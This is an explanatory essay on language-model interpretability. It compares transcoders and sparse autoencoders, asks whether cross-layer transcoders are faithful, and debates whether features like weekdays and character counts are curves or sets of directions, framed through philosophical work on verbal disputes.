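$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two tables. At *p*, the tables above differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6 even though the output error is zero. Computing whole tables for a language model would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead multiplies both tables by a random vector *v* and penalises the squared difference between the results, which on average equals the full penalty up to a constant factor. In the example, the difference is ($v_2 + v_3$, $v_1 + v_3$, $v_1 + v_2$). If the entries of *v* are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the square of each of these three sums averages 2, so the penalty again averages 6.

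With this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, but the latents for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah presents this as an informal, preliminary result and points out two problems.

A transcoder can largely avoid a sparsity penalty by using latents that are only weakly active but still contribute fully to its Jacobian. Consider a latent with strength ReLU(100$x_1$ − 99.9) that adds 0.01 times its strength to the first output. When $x_1$ is 1, its strength is 0.1 and it adds only 0.001 to the output. But the output changes at a rate of 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the latent contributes as much to the Jacobian as a real one would. It adds little to a penalty on the sum of the strengths. A penalty that comes closer to counting active latents discourages such latents more.

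A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network stores a direction across ten neurons that also help store other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that direction and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. He regards the small components as a by-product of superposition and thinks a transcoder should ignore them.

Sparsity also limits what a transcoder can match. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* notes that a ReLU MLP divides its input space into regions and acts on each as a linear function of relatively high rank, so it responds to changes in many independent directions. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of one term per active latent, so with 50 active latents it can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. Whether this mismatch is a fault depends on how much of the MLP's Jacobian is a by-product. Two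 researchers could agree about every entry in both tables and still disagree about that. Their disagreement would be about the network, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it.

People can agree on all the facts about a transcoder and still have a verbal dispute about whether it is "faithful". The absolute value of *x* also equals 2ReLU(*x*) − *x*, so a transcoder with a direct linear connection from input to output could use one latent per input where the layer has two neurons. Its outputs would always be right, and its Jacobian would match the layer's everywhere except at zero, where the absolute value has no slope. It would pass the test that Ameisen and colleagues use for mechanistic faithfulness, because it responds to any change in its inputs just as the layer does. But it would not be faithful in the sense of using the same steps as the layer, as one can tell by reading the layer's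 weights or switching off one of its neurons.

### Two steps reported as one

A single-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the network's own computation, because it must reproduce the network's actual state after one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its latents can write directly to later layers.

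*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Georg Lange and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. They built a two-layer network with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is 1 or −1. It checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
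$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The sum *e* + *f* is 1 if *a* and *b* differ and 0 if they don't, and *g* + *h* does the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer computes ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latent that read from the second layer. Instead, latents that read *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* wrote the final answer directly. Four of these each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is 1. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reproduced both outputs perfectly, but they preserved the second step of the computation.

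One person might say that the network's only features are combinations of the original inputs, and another that it also has features for "*a* and *b* differ" and "*c* and *d* differ". If they stop using the word "feature", they can still disagree about whether the second layer computes its answer from the first layer's output. They can test this by setting *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to zero between the layers and leaving the original inputs alone. The real network then always outputs 0, but the cross-layer transcoder's prediction for the second layer does not change, because it never depended on those four numbers. The dispute is therefore substantive, and the cross-layer account is wrong.

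The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues charge a latent of strength *a* an amount

$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$$

where *W* is all the latent's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and *c* are constants. If a latent writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2, whereas four separate latents would have a total length of 4. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so extra length costs a strongly active latent almost nothing. It is therefore cheaper to have an early latent write to a later layer than to switch on another latent there.

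In language models, the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 that often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They then examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The single-layer transcoders had some latents that promoted forms of "sell" and others that activated on lists of present-tense verbs. When the researchers steered against the verb latents, the model wrote "selling" instead, and it changed in a similar way on a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to the verb latents in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that Gemma simply looks up a memorised text.

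The steering results suggest that Gemma uses a general rule about verb forms to produce this word, because a lookup for one licence would not explain the effect on an invented one. Lange and colleagues still allow that the cross-layer account may be right about the memorised text and that the single-layer transcoders may have added a step. Since steering does not show that a model normally relies on a direction, a better test would be to remove the verb direction from Gemma's activations on many memorised and invented licences and see how often the predicted word changes.

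Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a similar difference in a task that was already partly understood. GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier years. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents and found some that were clearly relevant, but they did not implement the same comparison between years. One generally promoted late years whatever the prompt, so it could promote 62 even when the year in the prompt was 90. Another was active only when the year in the prompt was between 6 and 14, and it promoted years from about 10 to 30.

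The two accounts can both be right about GPT-2's answers, since many narrow latents could add up to the comparison that a few neurons make, but they conflict if each is meant to describe GPT-2's steps. Goodfire selected its latents using only the prompt with 1711, which may explain why some of them specialise in years close to 11. If a narrow latent corresponds to a separate step in GPT-2, removing its direction from the model should harm completions for the years it specialises in but not for other years.

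### A language model with known units

We can look up the right answer in a hand-built network, but such networks do not process language. Three of the researchers who tested SAEs with random parts have since built a network that does process language and whose MLP output vectors are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output at each word. The output is therefore exactly a sum of eight vectors, each multiplied by a positive strength or zero. The researchers know all 8,192 vectors because they are the neurons' output weights.

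The neurons are also unusually readable. Labels were 87% accurate at predicting when the neurons would activate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing gives 50%. One neuron activates on loud noises, and another on the moral at the end of a story.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle layer, giving each 8,192 latents with eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the latent whose direction was most similar to the neuron's output vector. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. If all the directions were random, the best match among 8,192 in this model's 256 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder also reproduced the outputs better, with an error of 1%, compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

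The question "Which tool finds the true features?" can be restated without the contested words as "Which tool's directions are closer to the vectors that the neurons add to the output?" For this layer, the transcoder's are closer. Eva could reply that she only meant to describe the outputs, and that a direction common among the outputs need not belong to any one neuron. That is fair for a description, but it does not help if she wants to recover the layer's own parts, which Korznikov and colleagues take to be the aim of both methods. The SAE's description of the outputs was also no more accurate than the transcoder's.

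This result may seem surprising, because the SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct, while the transcoder has to predict it from the layer's input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE can lower its error by using convenient directions that have little to do with how the layer works, and that predicting outputs from inputs rules out many of these. They add that the conditions were ideal for the SAE, since its decoder could have consisted of the true vectors.

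But an SAE also has to identify the eight vectors present in the output, using one inner product per latent and a selection rule. The 8,192 vectors overlap a great deal in 256 dimensions, so this simple encoder might fail even with the right decoder. The transcoder avoids this problem because the layer itself selects its neurons by inner products with the input, so a transcoder could in principle copy the layer's input weights. Fixing the SAE's decoder at the true vectors and training only the encoder would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder. If the error remained high, training the decoder as well might lower it by moving the decoder away from the true vectors.

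### Latents that match single neurons

Ordinary models have no list of true units to compare latents with, but latents can be compared with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In these models, different inputs can give the same neuron a strongly positive or a strongly negative activation, so the paper counts each neuron twice, with a separate input direction for each sign. A latent matches a neuron if its encoder row and decoder direction both have a similarity of more than about 0.6 or 0.7 to that neuron's input and output directions, respectively.

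Such latents are a minority of most dictionaries, but they are active far more often than the others. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they account for 9% of one transcoder's latents and 64% of its activity. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the figures are 37% and 83%. These latents are usually less prominent in the early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, using a measure from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues' *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. The measure treats each Jacobian as one long vector and takes the cosine similarity between the two. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-matched latents alone scored the same, and all the other latents together scored only about 0.05. The MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian better than the transcoder did, scoring 0.1 to 0.2 higher in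 the late layers of six Gemma transcoders.

The comparison favors neuron-matched latents, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms for individual neurons. Still, if the other latents captured real combinations of neurons, their terms should add up to more than 0.05. Part of the shortfall could be the by-product of superposition that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore. The measure covers only small changes to the input, as Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge, so it does not show how the latents would behave under larger interventions.

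Transcoders, like SAEs, vary with the random seed, and neurons account for much of what stays the same across seeds. The table shows results for pairs of TopK transcoders trained on the same Gemma layer from different seeds.

| Latents in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

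In the smallest transcoders, 78% of the shared latents match neurons, but in the largest just under half do. The share depends even more on the type of transcoder. Transcoders with 262,000 latents that use a learned threshold instead of a fixed number of active latents shared about 67,000 latents, and only 13,000 of these matched neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the remaining latents, which number at least 54,000. Neurons explain most of the agreement between TopK transcoders, but other latents also recur.

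The same pattern appears in SAEs trained on this layer's output. With a looser threshold of 0.5, about 4% of their latents matched neurons. Of these, 83% recurred with another seed, compared with 1% of the rest. If Eva and Finn worked on this layer, their dictionaries would probably overlap most in the latents that match neurons. They could agree about those latents even if Eva described only contents and Finn described computation.

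Some neuron-matched latents clearly matter to the model's behaviour. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that wrote to the same part of activation space and found 87 in one transcoder. When they subtracted the contributions of all 87 from the MLP's output, accuracy fell to 31%.

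Of these 87 latents, 63 had directions close to those of the addition neurons, and removing only those reduced accuracy to 75%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But if they removed all 87 at the same strength as the 63, the other 24 must account for the further drop from 75% to 31%, and so may not be artefacts. The 24 might contain a backup for information that the 63 normally supply. Removing the 63 first and then the 24 one at a time could test this.

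Bigrams, common pairs of words such as "social security", are the best counterexamples to the view that only neurons matter. For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the latent and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that activated the chosen latent most strongly contained the bigram in 76% of cases, compared with 0% for the chosen neuron. Groups of eight neurons could still detect the bigrams very well, so the MLP contained the information, but no single neuron specialised in a bigram.

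They also found latents in layer 22 that activated mainly on the word "red" and were roughly mixtures of a few neurons. One of these neurons responds to both "red" and "transparent", and another to colours in general. The direction of one "red" latent had a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the most similar single neuron.

"Are transcoder features just neurons?" is therefore two questions. The first is how many latents match single neurons, which can be measured once people agree on a threshold and on whether to count latents or activity. The second is whether the remaining latents describe anything that the model uses as a unit, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain about this. One could test it for bigrams by removing the "social security" direction when the phrase occurs, and comparing the effect with that of removing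 an equally large random mixture of the same neurons' outputs. If only the first removal affected later predictions about pensions or benefits, the latent would have captured something that the model uses. If the latent merely combined separate effects of "social" and "security", removing those effects one at a time should produce the same result.

Cross-layer transcoders offer some further support for Lange and colleagues. In two of them, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder row resembled that of any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call the result preliminary. It cannot show by itself that the connections to later layers are wrong, because a computation spread over several layers need not match a neuron in any one of them.

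### Is a network built to be sparse a fair judge?

The Sparse Transformer's MLPs have much the same form as a transcoder. Both take inner products with the input, keep a few of the results and add up the corresponding vectors. A transcoder might do well in such a network because of this similarity, and lose its advantage in a model such as Gemma, where each neuron multiplies two functions of the input and the number of neurons active at once is rarely limited to a fixed value.

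Korznikov and colleagues tried to rule this out by varying the transcoder. They allowed four or 16 active latents instead of eight, and tried two other dictionary designs. The transcoder scored higher than the SAE every time. With four active latents, for example, it scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378. This shows that the transcoder's advantage doesn't require an exact match in the number of active units, but every version still used one set of inner products followed by a selection. Training a sparse model with Gemma's kind of neuron and repeating the comparison would be a more demanding check.

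More fundamentally, the test treats the neurons as the correct decomposition. This is reasonable for the Sparse Transformer, whose neurons do the computing and are easy to interpret. But many neurons in an ordinary model like Gemma are polysemantic, so a transcoder that recovered Gemma's neurons perfectly would be faithful to the MLP but no easier to interpret.

Similarity to the original neurons is also a poor measure of how well a replacement performs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained copies of a Gemma MLP with the same kind of neurons and no sparsity limit. The copy with as many neurons as the original left only about 2% of the variation in the outputs unexplained, yet it had close matches for 73% of the original's neurons. A copy with half as many neurons had close matches for 28%. In a copy with a quarter as many, no neuron closely matched an original one that activated on opening brackets,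 but other punctuation neurons, including one for dashes, together produced much of its effect. We therefore can't infer from the SAE's score of 0.465 how much of the Sparse Transformer's behaviour one could predict with it, though the score is evidence against treating the SAE as a list of that model's parts.

Korznikov and colleagues also compressed their sparse layer into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as before. Each neuron in the small layer combined roughly 150 of the original neurons, which often had unrelated meanings. The similarity between its weights and a weighted average of those neurons' weights was about 0.6, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. If ordinary MLPs are in effect compressed versions of wider, sparser ones, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, the small layer is a better model of Gemma than the sparse layer is.

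Eva and Finn could therefore train their dictionaries on the compressed layer and compare the results with both sets of known neurons. If Finn's latents matched the 8,192 original neurons, that would be good evidence that transcoders can undo this kind of compression. If they instead matched the 1,024 neurons of the small layer, much as many transcoder latents match Gemma's neurons, he would have recovered the parts that now do the computing but not the sparse units they approximate. For someone who knew both sets of weights, and how each neuron in one set related to those in the other, the only question left about the layer would be which set to call its "real features".

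## One curve or many directions, when both sides predict nearly the same

Researchers can also disagree about the shape of the units. Suppose Gina says that a language model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, while Hugo says that it has a separate direction for each day. Hugo can cover Gina's circle as finely as she likes by adding latents, and the more he adds, the harder it is to find a measurement on which they differ.

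### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles by grouping an SAE's latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and plotting the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. A preliminary exploration, *CLT Features Sharpen the Cyclical Day of Week Manifold*, found the weekday circle in a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, so it is not unique to SAEs.

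Engels and colleagues counted a circle as one unit only if it did not split into simpler ones. A unit splits if some choice of axes makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it is a mixture of things that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and no straight line passes through much of it. When they scored a thousand groups of GPT-2 latents this way, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

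These scores describe only where the activations lie. To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly. In Mistral and Llama, they then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also moved the activation to places inside and outside the circle that no ordinary prompt produces, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

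So the circle carries the starting day into the calculation, though the model may do the addition in some other way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues suggesting that Llama uses base-10 addition for such cycles. Hugo can accept all of this, because if he has seven directions in Gina's plane, each marks an angle.

### Counting characters

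*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in the current line. To predict where a line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model must track this count, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well by the third line.

They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A dictionary of ten million latents, fitted to several layers at once, contained ten whose strength rose and fell smoothly with the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the count grew, and for most counts two of the ten were active.

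They then averaged the second-layer activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. A linear formula still predicted the count from an early activation with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that a model stores a number along a straight line. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, their averages closely followed the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions.

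Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also took a prompt in which the line already had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. They subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

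Gina and Hugo would both have predicted these results. The average for 60 characters is a point on Gina's curve, and Hugo can write it as a mixture of neighbouring latents. The interventions show that Haiku uses the count stored in this subspace, but not which description of it is better.

In the research, the latents came before the curve. The team had begun with probes and patching but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. An attribution graph of latents then showed them the steps: the current count, the line width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word.

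The curves then made it much clearer how the model detects that a line is almost full. How much an attention head draws on an earlier word depends on an inner product between transformed activations. Certain heads in Haiku twist the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, and the inner product therefore peaks when the line is almost full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together can distinguish them. After finding one head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that others must exist.

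Hugo can describe the same head with a table of the interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual, and call the extra pieces in the latents' version a "complexity tax". Part of this added complexity is the work of labeling the pieces. In the follow-up *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, SAE latents again rose and fell with position, but automatic labels often didn't identify their role in counting.

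### How many latents a circle needs

Let an activation be a point on a circle of radius one, and give Hugo *n* latents whose directions are evenly spaced round it. If the activation is at an angle φ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that latent is cos φ, and the squared error that remains is sin² φ. No point is further than π/*n* from a direction, so with one latent on, the largest squared error is

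$$\sin^2(\pi/n)$$

| Latents | Largest squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 0.0032 |

Each doubling of *n* cuts the error to about a quarter. An ordinary encoder can do this too. For *n* = 8, each latent's row is its own direction and its threshold is cos 22.5°, or 0.924.

If two latents can be active at once, Hugo needs only three in total. Any point between two neighbouring directions is an exact sum of them with positive strengths, as long as they are less than 180 degrees apart. An SAE may still learn many more than three because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose each active latent adds 0.05 to the loss. Activating a second latent then lowers the loss only if it removes more than 0.05 of squared error, and with 14 or more latents, the first leaves less error than that at every point on the circle.

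SAEs for real models seem to mix two ways of representing a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish a compact solution, in which a few latents span the whole subspace that contains the curve, from tiling, in which each latent covers one stretch of the curve. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with many partly redundant latents for each curve. For calendar years, some latents carried information about the decade, while others activated every ten years and tracked the last digit.

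Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves also help explain why SAEs differ between training runs, since many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. On a plain circle, this explanation works only if the set is small. If three evenly spaced latents are rotated by 60 degrees, each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its nearest counterpart in the original set, well below the usual threshold of 0.7 for counting a latent as shared. With eight latents, even the worst rotation leaves a similarity of 0.92, so a researcher would count them all as shared.

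Gina's circle shows which latents are neighbours, information that Hugo's list of directions leaves out however small his error becomes. In the worked example he can recover it from the directions, because neighbours among the eight latents have a similarity of 0.71 and latents two places apart are perpendicular. This was harder in Llama, where Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperatures, and tried five ways of sorting the nine back into their families. Sorting them by the similarity between their decoder directions failed. The best methods used records of which latents were on together, and one of these was a model from physics that estimates how strongly each latent in a pair promotes or suppresses the other. The test was small, but it suggests that Hugo needs the activations as well as the dictionary to recover what Gina's description already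 includes.

### Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday

Gina can also interpret the points between the days on her circle. If the circle represents time, the point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday should stand for something like midnight. Hugo's seven directions give him no reason to expect that. Olah's 2024 note *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* proposed testing whether a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between the two days, which would be some evidence for a continuous representation.

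Engels and colleagues had tried something similar with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral's later layers, the early phrases lay nearer to the previous day and the late phrases nearer to the next.

Another approach is to push the activation along the curve and watch the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations between concept values in 50 steps. When they followed the weekday curve near the end of the network, the output changed smoothly from one day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues also report smooth changes between days in Llama. (Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line, but the straight-line version replaced the whole activation, while the curved version changed only 64 of its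 components. The shape of the path may therefore not account for all of the difference.)

Gupta and colleagues doubted that smooth outputs showed a continuous representation. Near the end of a network, a change in the activation passes almost directly into the scores for the next word, so a smooth change should produce smooth outputs whether or not the representation is continuous. They built the weekday curve in the same way for Llama 3.1 8B but steered at layer 2, so that many later layers would process the change. The output now changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and then changing quickly on the way to the next.

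They also measured how much a tiny change to the activation at layer 2 altered the activation at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier work had linked such regions with activations that occur in ordinary use.

Next, they looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days, and found that Llama evidently represents the time of day elsewhere. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Given a prompt like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving equally far off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, made the prediction 1.1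 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. As prompts of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became more evenly balanced, the activation moved from one day's point straight towards the centre. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

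For weekdays, the evidence favours Hugo about the points in between, though it is weaker than it looks because the scores for the weekday names themselves produce much of the step pattern. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circular arrangement is real. Engels and colleagues did not make continuity part of their definition, and seven separate points on a circle are still hard to split, since no straight line passes through more than two of them. Both sides can therefore agree that the days form a circle, if that describes how the seven points are arranged. It is doubtful that every position on the circle stands for a time.

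The week has only seven days, so days may be a poor guide to quantities with many values. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* describes an experiment by Sarfati and colleagues in which Llama 3.2 1B reads numbers drawn at random from a distribution. As the researchers varied one property of the distribution, the activations traced out a curve. Character counts are another good case, because ordinary text can produce any count.

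Gupta and colleagues' method would give Gina and Hugo something to disagree about there. If small pushes had the least effect at the directions of Hugo's ten latents, those places on the curve would have a special role in Haiku's computation. If the effect varied smoothly, without dips at the ten directions, the latents would look more like marks on a ruler. Gurnee and colleagues report that dictionaries of different sizes divide the count into very similar ranges, so the divisions are not arbitrary. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the divisions, which could happen even if the ten directions had no special role in the computation.

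### Is the curve simpler?

Suppose the effect does vary smoothly and Hugo accepts this. He extends his dictionary with a list of neighbours and a rule for mixing them, and he and Gina now predict the same result for every input and intervention. They may still argue about whether Haiku "really" has one curve or ten directions.

In his 2025 note on transcoders, Olah treats this as a question of simplicity, separate from mechanistic faithfulness. Many separate latents might approximate a curve accurately, and they would then make the network harder to understand without giving people false beliefs about it. If he is right, Gina and Hugo have no remaining disagreement about Haiku, though they may still disagree about which description to teach.

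One way to measure which description is simpler is to count the bits each takes. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) does this for SAEs and treats sparsity as a special case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise measures the conciseness of an SAE's account of an activation by the number of bits needed to describe the latents. Sparsity and length don't always change together, as the case of Ada and Ben showed. Hugo has one latent on whether he uses 8 latents or 32, but identifying it takes 3 bits with 8 latents and 5 bits with 32.

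Gina has no advantage at this stage. If she rounds the angle to one of 32 values, she needs 5 bits, as Hugo does, and if Hugo fixes his strengths at one, their largest errors are the same. She does worse for weekdays, because naming one of seven equally likely days takes 2.8 bits, and the extra precision in her angle is wasted if the model never uses the angles between days.

Gina's advantage is a shorter dictionary. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, Hugo's 32 directions take 131,072 numbers, while Gina needs 8,192 for the two directions that define the plane, plus the formula for a circle. But Hugo can store the same two directions and use the same formula to write each of his 32 as a combination of them, which makes his dictionary about as short as hers. The saving comes from using a code that can express "evenly spaced round a circle" briefly, and either of them can use that code.

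The counting curve shows how easily the order can flip. Gina stores six directions, plus six coordinates for each of 150 counts. With activations of the same length (4,096 numbers), that makes 25,476 numbers, fewer than the 40,960 in Hugo's ten decoder directions. But if his directions lie in her six dimensions, as their close fit to the curve suggests, he can store her six directions and six coordinates for each of his ten latents, which makes 24,636. Gina can then match his total by storing only ten points and a rule for drawing a smooth curve through them.

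The same thing happens with the attention heads. If the line width also had ten latents, Hugo's table would have a hundred entries for each head, while Gina needs little more than one offset. He could shorten the table by noting that its entries depend mostly on the difference between count and width, but then he would be describing the twist.

By a standard theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, however much data there is to describe. This helps when one description is much longer than the other in every reasonable language, but not for Gina and Hugo, whose descriptions differ by at most a few hundred numbers once each has borrowed the other's shortcuts.

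A code also doesn't reflect how people read. *Interpretability as Compression* argues that an explanation should let people interpret each latent separately, and Hugo's list is meant to allow this. Bhalla and colleagues in effect reply that latents on a curve make sense only as a group. If Gina calls her description simpler because it has fewer parts, and Hugo calls his simpler because readers can interpret its parts one at a time, their dispute about simplicity is verbal.

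### Could one description be the right one?

Gina may feel that this misses her point. She favors the curve because she thinks it is what Haiku has, not because it is short, and she thinks Hugo's latents are a way of describing it.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary objects. One says that only particles exist, and another says that tables exist too. Wherever the second speaks of a table, the first can speak of particles arranged as a table, so they can agree about every particle. As Chalmers reports the exchange, Hirsch treats many such disputes as verbal, and in effect denies that "exist" has a single basic meaning for the two sides to disagree about. Sider replies that these disputes concern an especially fundamental meaning of "exist", so one side can be right even though the other can translate everything it says.

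Gina and Hugo's dispute is verbal by Hirsch's test of the two imagined laboratories, since by assumption each side could accept all of the other's papers after translation. The translation must cover points off the curve too. For example, Hugo's dictionary has a code for half of "20 characters" plus half of "100 characters", so Gina must be able to describe what Haiku does at that point.

To follow Sider, Gina would have to say that curves fit the network's structure better than lists of directions do. Part of that claim is testable. She might mean that the heads slide the whole curve along and treat no direction on it as special, which anyone can check by reading the weights. But Hugo has already agreed to facts like these. To go beyond them, Gina must claim that the curve is more fundamental in a sense that no measurement reflects.

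That is harder to believe about a network than about existence. Sider means a notion so basic that it is part of the structure of the world. Gina's curve and Hugo's directions are both patterns in the same stored numbers, so presumably neither is fundamental in Sider's sense, even if something else in Haiku is.

### Bedrock

Gina could still say that this is one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes, which are real disputes that can't be restated in more basic words. In a language whose only predicate was "tall", people couldn't restate a dispute about who is tall, but it could still be real. English may have disputes like this too. Two people might agree about everything in a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it is conscious, and Chalmers thinks this is a substantive question.

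He also thinks bedrock disputes are rare. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine, purpose and history but not about whether it is a car, they disagree about the word "car". "Feature" looks much more like "car" than "conscious", because people who argue about features can say what they mean in other terms, such as a direction, a property of the text or a step in an algorithm. When two researchers agree about all of those, it is hard to see what other fact about the network could make one of them right.

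"Uses" is not a good candidate for bedrock either, because we can replace "Haiku uses the count" with statements about what happens to its line breaks when someone removes or changes the count. "Represents" is harder, because what makes a pattern of numbers *about* characters is an old philosophical problem, and Chalmers expects some philosophers to add intentional states, which are states about something, to the list of basic concepts. But we can again list the conditions a representation has to meet. For the counting curve, these might include varying with the count, guiding the line break, and having developed in training because it guides the line break, and Gina and Hugo can agree on all three.

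The best candidate is "explains". Chalmers lists explanation as "just possibly" a bedrock concept, because so many philosophical disputes become disputes about what explains what. His definition of a verbal dispute also relies on the concept, since a dispute counts as verbal only if a disagreement about meaning explains it.

Gina and Hugo could argue about why Haiku attends to the last line break when a line is nearly full. Gina says it does so because the head slides one curve along another. Hugo says it does so because particular count latents interact with particular width latents, and that the sliding merely summarizes those interactions. But they agree about how the head would respond to any change.

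Gina and Hugo should try the subscript gambit before calling this dispute bedrock. Gina may want an explanation₁, which brings many facts under one pattern, and Hugo an explanation₂, which lists the interactions that produce each result. Gina can accept Hugo's table as a good explanation₂, while Hugo can accept the curve as a good explanation₁ and agree that it helped Gurnee and colleagues predict more heads before finding them. Most people would then have nothing left to argue about.

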